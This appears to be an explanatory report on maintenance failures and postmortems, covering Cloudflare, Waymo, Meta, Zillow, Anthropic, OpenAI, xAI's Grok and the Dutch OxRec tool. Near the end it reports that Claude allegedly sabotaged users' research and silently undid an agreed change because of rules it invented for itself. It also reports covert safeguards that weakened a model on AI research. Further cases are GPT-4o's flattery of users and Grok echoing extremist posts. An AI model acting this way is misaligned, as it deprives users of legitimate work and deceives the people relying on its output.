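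Prince's first list of remedies included checking internally generated files as strictly as files from customers, and adding more switches for turning off a feature everywhere. It did not include releasing new settings in stages, which Cloudflare would soon rank first. On 5 December, a new setting in a security tool disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) explained that it had always released new software in stages, beginning with its own employees, but had sent new settings everywhere within seconds, including those that caused both outages.

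By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing settings for the products that handle customers' traffic gradually, as it does with software, and with automatic rollback. If a machine can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one it lets traffic through unscored. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The company also found that some of its tools depended on the network they were meant to repair, so it gave more staff emergency access to its tools, and in April more than 200 people practised using that access.

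### Waymo's fleet in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to its current fleet size.

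A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. The stopped cars also hold up other traffic.

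Waymo (2026), a filing to California's transport regulator, gives a fuller account. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and the cars handled them for hours. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. During the outage, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. Waymo cautions that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

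The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that somebody had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but that figure is apparently the number of stops, not the number of taxis.

The driving model seems to have worked much as intended. Waymo had kept a rule from its early deployment after the fleet outgrew it, and didn't have enough remote staff to handle a citywide surge in requests. It also had no alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, and added one only afterwards. Waymo can now also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

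Waymo's first post leaves out details that others reported. Waymo says in the post that it paused the service as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. The SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

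Waymo released the numbers in its filing only under pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed its count of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still wouldn't disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Without the staffing figure, outsiders can't judge whether Waymo had too few remote workers all along or had reasonable staffing that a freak event overwhelmed. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that the outage shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

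### Meta's ranking fault of 2021 to 2022

A fault in Facebook's News Feed lasted about five months. The public learned of it in March 2022, when The Verge, a technology news site, published details from a leaked internal incident report by engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Facebook demotes many posts it considers harmful instead of deleting them, ranking them lower so that fewer people see them. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from people whom fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods were getting up to 30% more views worldwide, when the system should have been demoting them. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

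According to the internal report, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a test soon after its introduction might have found nothing. The engineers saw the rise in views within weeks at most and were trying to explain it, so this wasn't a typical monitoring gap. They hadn't found the cause, and as at Cloudflare, the fault kept disappearing, which probably made it harder to diagnose.

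Meta confirmed the incident but described it differently from its engineers. They had called it a massive ranking failure that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks, which doesn't mean that half the posts people saw were harmful. A spokesperson mentioned five occasions of inconsistent demotion, with small, temporary increases in internal metrics and no meaningful long-term effect. Both accounts could be true, because a few sharp rises can barely change a long-term average. But a reader who had only the spokesperson's account would not have learned about the 30%.

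### Did drift sink Zillow's home-buying business?

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy houses, renovate them and resell them a few months later. It set its offers partly with a model that forecast resale prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter alone.

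People who write about machine learning often present this as a textbook case of drift, in which a model trained on data from a booming market became less accurate when the market cooled.

Zillow's own documents support only part of this story. The company told its shareholders that it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for, so its forecasts were wrong. But its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of the task, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Retraining the model more often or watching its errors more closely would have helped if the problem was drift, but even perfect maintenance wouldn't have saved the business if nobody can forecast house prices months ahead as accurately as it needed.

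Zillow was buying so many houses that even a modest error was expensive. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. If each house cost $350,000, a round figure for illustration, and prices across the whole market ended up 5% below the forecast, the loss on one quarter's purchases would be about $170 million. Errors on individual houses tend to cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market doesn't. A loss of this size therefore doesn't prove that the model had badly deteriorated.

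Managers' decisions also mattered. In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new purchases because of a backlog of renovations. The longer a house waits for renovation, the further ahead its price has to be forecast. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also added to the model's prices to win more houses, which would mean that some of the overpayment wasn't the model's error.

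Showing that drift was responsible would require the model's monthly forecast errors and a record of when Zillow retrained it. The company's letter to shareholders contained neither. Drift may well have contributed, because price growth did change during 2021, but the case is much weaker evidence of harm from poor maintenance than is commonly thought.

### What authors leave out and who never writes

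Even the timeline, usually the strongest part of a postmortem, depends on what the author counts. In Prince's timeline, Cloudflare's outage lasted about three hours until the main repair and more than five and a half hours until everything worked again. A month later, Cloudflare said the outage had lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It may have subtracted the time when the network briefly recovered, but it didn't say so.

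Outsiders can check some of the rest of Prince's account. ThousandEyes also recorded the errors from about 11:30, and it found that the pages Cloudflare uses to challenge suspected bots were missing, as they would be if the bot module had failed to start. Prince published the faulty database query, so any engineer can see the missing condition. Outsiders can't check why nobody caught the mistake in review, or whether the team had time to look. Prince attributes it to "assumptions made in the past", which describes the code but leaves out the people who worked on it. As chief executive, he has obvious reasons not to say more.

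Published cases can't show how often such failures happen either. Prince calls the outage Cloudflare's worst since 2019 but doesn't say how many smaller ones there were. Chen and colleagues had complete records of hundreds of thousands of incidents, but company policy required them to withhold the exact numbers. They also had to report repair times in unnamed units, with averages of 1.12 for generative AI and 0.65 for other services. Readers can therefore tell that generative AI repairs took about 70% longer, but not whether they took hours or days.

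Most organisations with a failing model never write a postmortem. Huyen retells an executive's story about a company that paid consultants to build a model of weekly demand for groceries. The model worked well at first, but a year later the company was consistently ordering too much of some items, which went out of date, and too little of others, which lost it sales. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until these became too bad to use. Nobody there had the job of maintaining the model, so the company then had to choose between paying the same consultants again, paying others even more, or hiring its own team. There was no outage or crash, and no regulator to ask questions, so the story is known only because the executive told it to Huyen, who was writing a course.

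## Postmortems from the makers of chatbots and coding assistants

When Cloudflare's proxies failed, visitors saw an error page, but a language model that is running badly usually still produces fluent text, only somewhat worse than the week before. There is also seldom a later outcome, such as a loan default, to check the text against. The companies that run chatbots therefore find it hard to tell a fault from the usual complaints of millions of users. Since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each publicly explained some of their failures. Like other companies, they choose what to disclose, but some of these accounts are unusually detailed.

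### Between the model and its user

A trained language model is a fixed set of numbers, but the responses users get also depend on the programs around it, which engineers change frequently.

When someone types a question, a router picks one of many servers to handle it. Another program puts the system prompt and the earlier conversation in front of the question and adds settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the server divides the work among dozens. A company that uses several kinds of chip needs different code for each. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and aims for equal quality on all of them.

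The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Very unlikely tokens tend to be nonsense, so the sampler usually discards them before picking. In top-p sampling, it keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a threshold, such as 0.99. Servers cache their work on a conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again with each new message, and they delete the cache when the conversation has been idle for a while.

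### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Some Claude users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the programs that serve the models.

The first began on 5 August, when a router started sending some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing these servers for very long conversations of up to a million tokens, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests, though the postmortem doesn't explain why. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

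About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while another had no trouble. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

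The second fault was a bad setting that engineers installed on the TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

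### A repair that uncovered an older bug

The third fault, in token selection, had a longer history. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its TPU code sometimes lost the most probable token when the sampler was supposed to choose it. The cause was inconsistent rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handles those faster.

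An invented example shows how a token can be lost this way. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4214, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4219, and one step records 0.4219 as the highest probability. If a later step uses 32-bit numbers and keeps only tokens with at least that probability, it drops the most likely token because 0.4214 is below 0.4219.

Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the TPU code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but for some combinations of settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, it returned completely wrong results. Sculley and colleagues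 described a similar hazard for model inputs, where correcting one error exposes whatever had come to depend on it.

The bug was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the bug. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which takes slightly more computing time.

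### Why Anthropic's tests missed what users saw

Anthropic checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and manual spot checks, and tried them on a small group first, but none of this caught the three faults. One reason was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding benchmark typically records whether the finished program works, so a model that writes a stray Thai word and then corrects itself still passes, although a user watching it work would notice the word at once.

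The evaluations were also noisy, so a small decline could look like random variation. Engineers often needed users' conversations to reproduce a fault, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they can read them, especially conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Most users would want to keep those rules, even though they make faults harder to investigate. A hospital that monitors a risk score has less of this problem because it can look up its own patients' records.

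The faults also made each other harder to identify. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports looked random. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing, which seemed routine. Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. That seems a more basic gap than a weak benchmark, since staff could have seen the coincidence by comparing a simple log of changes with a daily count of complaints, even if this couldn't have proved the cause.

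Users were the first to notice these problems. In *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. The log also shows that the end date a status page gives for a fault can be wrong. On 9 September it described the routing bug as resolved, with 4 September as its last day. According to the postmortem, the rollout of the fix finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and on 18 September on Amazon's.

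InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collected reactions from other engineers. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of hardware was worth the harm to speed and customer experience. Mike Hearn, a programmer, was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known correct answer. He noted that Anthropic's published code for the compiler bug only printed its results, and that the promised remedies relied on more evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is reasonable, but an ordinary unit test could easily have missed the bug because it was intermittent. A test that compared the approximate method with the exact one for many different numbers of requests would have had a better chance of catching it.

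Todd Underwood, who had earlier helped count the outages in Google's pipeline and by then led reliability at Anthropic, said the summer had been rough, with other capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality checks on its live servers, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations.

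### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Six months later, users again said that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributed the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, a coding assistant that edits files and runs other programs. The changes also affected two related products but not the interface through which other companies' software uses the models directly.

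| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium would be slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so it made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, it made high the default again. This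 is the weakest of the three examples of maintenance failure, because nothing malfunctioned and Anthropic knew it was giving up some quality but misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available later. If a user returned after an hour, the server had deleted its cache and had to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme case, this meant processing 900,000 tokens, according to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (cited in InfoQ, 2026), and used up a significant part of the user's subscription limit. Engineers decided to shorten such conversations by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

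Instead, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude still had a record of its changes to files but not its reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. The deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users that their allowances were running out unusually fast, although the change was intended to save those allowances.

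This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, which a short test would never produce. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to find, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its own automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

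The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits immediately. Anthropic doesn't say what that evaluation measured, or whether 3% means three percentage points. The loss may be small, but it shows that an instruction about style can reduce the quality of code. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, but it could happen if a model does some of its reasoning in the text it writes.

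### Seven weeks of suspicion

Anthropic started investigating in early March and published its findings seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, and that many had assumed the problem was their own. The article's description of the decline as silent is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting, but it is accurate for the other two changes.

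Many people suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that the company seemed to be shorter of computing capacity than its rivals because it had grown faster than it expected. Anthropic denied that it ever degrades its models intentionally. Outsiders can't tell from the postmortem which motive was behind the two changes, because less reasoning and shorter conversations are both faster for the user and cheaper for the company. The bug is better evidence for Anthropic's account, because a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to break its own cache deliberately.

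The dates also leave some complaints unexplained. None of the three changes was in effect from 10 to 16 April, so anyone who noticed a decline that week was either running an old version of Claude Code or noticing something else. People's impressions of a chatbot vary from day to day even when nothing has changed, which is why Anthropic found the early reports hard to interpret.

In response, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It would also give any change that might reduce intelligence a trial period and a gradual rollout. These are standard precautions, and in September 2025 the company had said that it already released changes to small groups first. The new promise suggests that this practice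 had not covered prompts and default settings, a gap similar to the one in Cloudflare's staged releases.

### Have the promises held?

The faults of spring 2026 partly tested the promises Anthropic made in September 2025. They came from the product built on top of the servers that run its models, and Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that the servers themselves were unaffected. It probably couldn't have done so a year earlier. It had strengthened its server checks, and checking the live servers continuously may explain the improvement. But its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described, and it again found the causes through examples that users supplied.

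In *Elevated errors across many models*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News about a December 2025 outage at Anthropic, two people who said they had worked on the incident explained that a mistaken network setting had stopped traffic from reaching some of the company's servers. The engineers needed about 75 minutes to identify the problem, and some of their usual ways of limiting damage didn't work. The affected requests failed completely, which should be far easier to detect than a subtle loss of quality. One of the engineers said the internal review would focus on synthetic monitoring, in which a program regularly sends test requests from outside, as a customer would.

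It is harder to tell whether the controls promised in April 2026 have worked, because Anthropic has nothing to announce when an evaluation stops a bad system prompt before release. The complaints since then have been about something different. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a dispute in November 2026, when several users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine learning research and other work. The head of a dating company said that Claude had agreed to add a racial filter, then removed it without telling anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson replied within days that Claude sometimes becomes too attached to rules it invents for itself during long tasks. If so, the fault is in the model's behavior, and a check on prompts or server settings wouldn't necessarily have caught it.

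Anthropic's assurances had also become harder to accept by then. In June 2026, two months after writing that it never intentionally degrades its models, it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards designed to make the model less effective at certain tasks, mainly AI research, without telling the user. Pearl reports that users were outraged and Anthropic apologised for making the wrong tradeoff. The limits were a policy, not a maintenance failure, but they still make maintenance harder because Anthropic relies on its users to report faults, and a user who gets a poor answer now has to wonder whether the company intended it.

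None of these accounts from Anthropic describes an injury. People lost time, money and working code because of the faults, and those who trusted a worse answer than usual may have had other losses that nobody traced to the faults. OpenAI's best-known failure of 2025 posed a more direct risk to users.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, partly because many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

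The flaw came from training. OpenAI improves its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

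The update then passed nearly every check before release. It scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But one measure in such comparisons is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just used in training. A model trained to win approval will do well when approval is the measure, so this check could hardly have revealed the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress, and they rarely delayed a release.

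Some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

After the launch, maintenance worked fairly well. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release finished, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. A rollback like this is possible only if the old version is still available and working. By the test used for the other mixed cases, the sycophancy was a training flaw, since perfect upkeep of the update as released would have preserved it. OpenAI's release rules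 allowed the flaw to reach the public, and its monitoring and rollback limited the public's exposure to days instead of months.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and sometimes to let volunteers try a new version early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five such updates in under a year. A service built on ChatGPT's model could pass its developer's tests in March, and the model could then behave differently in April without notice.

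The report gives no count of people harmed, and one would be very difficult to make. Someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may never learn that the chatbot was unusually encouraging that weekend.

### Grok and its returning instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it on the social network X, so a fault in it can hurt people who have never used it. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

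xAI published an apology and an explanation on 12 July. It said that late in the evening of 7 July, Pacific time, engineers had updated a program that prepares requests before they reach the model. The update unintentionally brought back a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using, and they remained active for about 16 hours. By removing lines and watching the effect, xAI identified the ones responsible. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. When the post was extremist, so was the reply. xAI said that the underlying language model wasn't to blame, and that it had deleted the old code and restructured the system.

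If this explanation is complete, the incident was a maintenance failure much like Cloudflare's, in which a change to one program corrupted the input to another. Part of the explanation is plausible, since an instruction to match a post's tone would explain why Grok echoed extremists, and the worst posts did appear within the 16 hours.

There are good reasons to doubt that the old code was the only cause. The technology news site TechCrunch reported on Grok's remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood on 6 July, the day before the faulty update. That same weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's current instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July as the scandal grew. The deletion may have been a precaution, but it suggests that xAI's staff at first suspected an instruction they had added deliberately.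 Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which describes the model at least as much as the code around it. None of the three old lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A model that goes from "be blunt" to praising Hitler must have been fairly easy to push in that direction, so its training probably contributed. A fair test would give the same old instructions and the same posts to other companies' models, and to Grok with and without the line added that weekend. xAI ran broadly similar experiments but published only its conclusions.

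It was also the third time that year that xAI had blamed a change to Grok's instructions. In February users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed the review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

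Grok gave bad answers in July, within two months of these promises. Publishing the prompt is of limited use if another program can add instructions to it, and reviewing changes to the prompt doesn't catch a change in that program. The round-the-clock team should have been the strongest protection, since it could act without knowing the cause. Yet xAI says it observed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, and it didn't switch off Grok's replies until that afternoon, when screenshots of the answers had been spreading on X for hours. When a system publishes its output immediately, being able to stop it quickly matters more than diagnosing the fault correctly, which can be done later.

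### When the safeguard is what breaks

Chatbots usually have safeguards to keep bad answers from reaching people who shouldn't see them, and these need upkeep too. The incidents at Microsoft's cloud services showed that a content filter can block too much or too little. Blocking too little is probably discovered less often, because a customer whose harmless request is blocked will complain, while someone who receives material the filter should have stopped may have wanted it.

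In late April 2025, within days of the sycophantic update, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had written explicit sexual stories, after some prompting, for accounts its journalists had registered with ages from 13 to 17. OpenAI could have run the same test itself. Its rules prohibited such content, and the company said that a bug had allowed answers outside its guidelines and that it was deploying a fix.

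The potential harm to children was more serious than anything in Anthropic's postmortems, but OpenAI's public explanation was far shorter. OpenAI didn't say in that statement which part had failed, when the failure had begun or how many minors had received such material. The word "bug" could equally refer to a maintenance failure, such as a filter that had stopped running or a program that had failed to pass on the user's age, or to a training fault, such as a model that had never reliably learned to refuse teenagers.

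## Failures documented by inspectors, regulators and courts

OpenAI could call a fault in ChatGPT a bug without explaining further, but an official investigator can demand source code, internal documents and training material, and can question staff. Such investigations are slow and rare, but they don't depend on what an organisation chooses to publish, and they sometimes find faults the organisation didn't know about.

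### A reoffending score in the Dutch courts

Three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, including on how likely they are to reoffend. Since 2018 their staff have had to fill in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, before giving a final judgement. In 2023 and 2024 they did so more than 43,500 times a year. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, found that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly.

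OxRec adds up weights for 13 characteristics, such as age, income, previous violent offences and drug misuse. A formula turns the total into the probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, the tool labels a probability below 30% as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

Researchers at Oxford University fitted the weights to records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch launch, they tested the tool on 15,401 people in the Netherlands and found that it greatly overestimated the risk. They corrected this by multiplying all the predictions by a constant, which improves calibration but can't change the order in which the tool ranks people. The chance that it ranked someone who reoffended above someone who didn't was 0.75 in Sweden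 and 0.68 in the Netherlands. Part of this drop may come from definitions, which differ for 11 of the 13 characteristics. In Sweden, for example, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children.

### Three faults in the code

The inspectors compared the probation service's program with the published formulas and found three mistakes:

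- The program used the formula for prisoners on people who weren't in prison, and the other way round. Prisoners' risks came out too low and everyone else's too high.
- It counted people detained for less than six months as non-prisoners.
- For reoffending of any kind, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The wrong weight alone would turn a risk of 50% into about 48% in a model of this type. Swapping the formulas did far more damage.

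The mistake about short detentions did no harm while the formulas were swapped. The program wrongly labelled these people non-prisoners, but it also gave non-prisoners the prisoners' formula, so they ended up with the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given this group wrong scores for the first time, much as Anthropic's rounding fix exposed an older bug. The probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament about the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The letter mentions other adjustments, but not whether they included the rule for short detentions.

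The program's version history showed that all three mistakes dated from the launch in 2018, so staff had never used the tool that the Oxford researchers tested on Dutch records. A programmer could have discovered this in an afternoon by applying the published formula to a few invented cases and comparing the results with the program's output. The inspectors found that the service's software tests weren't sufficient to detect the errors.

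### Where the 21% comes from

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's program did.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average | 58%, by 1 point on average |
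| Largest errors | More than 15 points | About 5 points |
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For reoffending of any kind, about 21% of the combinations of answers were in the wrong category, and about two thirds of those should have been in a higher one. The share of real clients in the wrong category may differ, because some combinations are more common than others. Sex is one of the questions, so half the combinations describe women, who are a much smaller share of offenders. Many other combinations may never occur. The share of clients in the wrong category could be well above 21% if the common combinations lie near a category limit, and well below if they don't.

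The 21% also includes the effect of the developers' deliberate decision to drop two of the original OxRec's characteristics from the Dutch version without fitting the weights again. They dropped migration background because using it would be discriminatory, and severe mental illness because the test records didn't include it. They then gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners, and treated everybody as free of severe mental illness. As a result, people with psychosis, for example, get a score that is too low.

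The inspectorate could say that every prediction was wrong because each one treated the person as 30.75% a migrant, a value that is true of nobody. This standard is a little odd, since the "correct" prediction includes a characteristic that the service couldn't lawfully have used. The inspectorate's answer is that removing an input properly means refitting all the other weights, because the developers had estimated them together. That's sound, but it is a criticism of the design rather than the maintenance. The swapped formulas are the clearer maintenance failure, but the report doesn't separate their effect from that of the missing characteristics.

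The press release gives a higher figure than the report. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), an English version of the release from Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, states that the swap led to a wrong assessment in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", but does not explain the figure. It may be 21% rounded up, or it may count combinations with a wrong category for either kind of reoffending. That share must lie between 21%, if all the errors for violence occur in combinations that are already wrong for reoffending in general, and 27%, if none do. Either way, the release presents hypothetical combinations as actual recommendations and attributes the whole effect to the software. A member of parliament repeated the figure of a quarter in written questions, and the state secretary answered with the report's figures of 21% and 6%.

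### The developer's reply

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, objected to the report in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel said the original developers had no part in the local software, which the inspectorate doesn't dispute. Fazel also said the inspectorate had overstated how much the software underestimated risk. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, predicted risk differed by only about 1% on average.

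The two results may be closer than they look. In the inspectorate's simulation, the average error for violent reoffending was also about one point. For reoffending of any kind it was about five points, or about two if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It is unclear from the quoted email which kind of reoffending Fazel meant or whether errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A simulation that resembles the real population would be a better guide than a list of all combinations, so Fazel's figure deserves some weight, but nobody can check it without the details. Even if the average error is small, two points can be enough to change the label of someone near a category limit.

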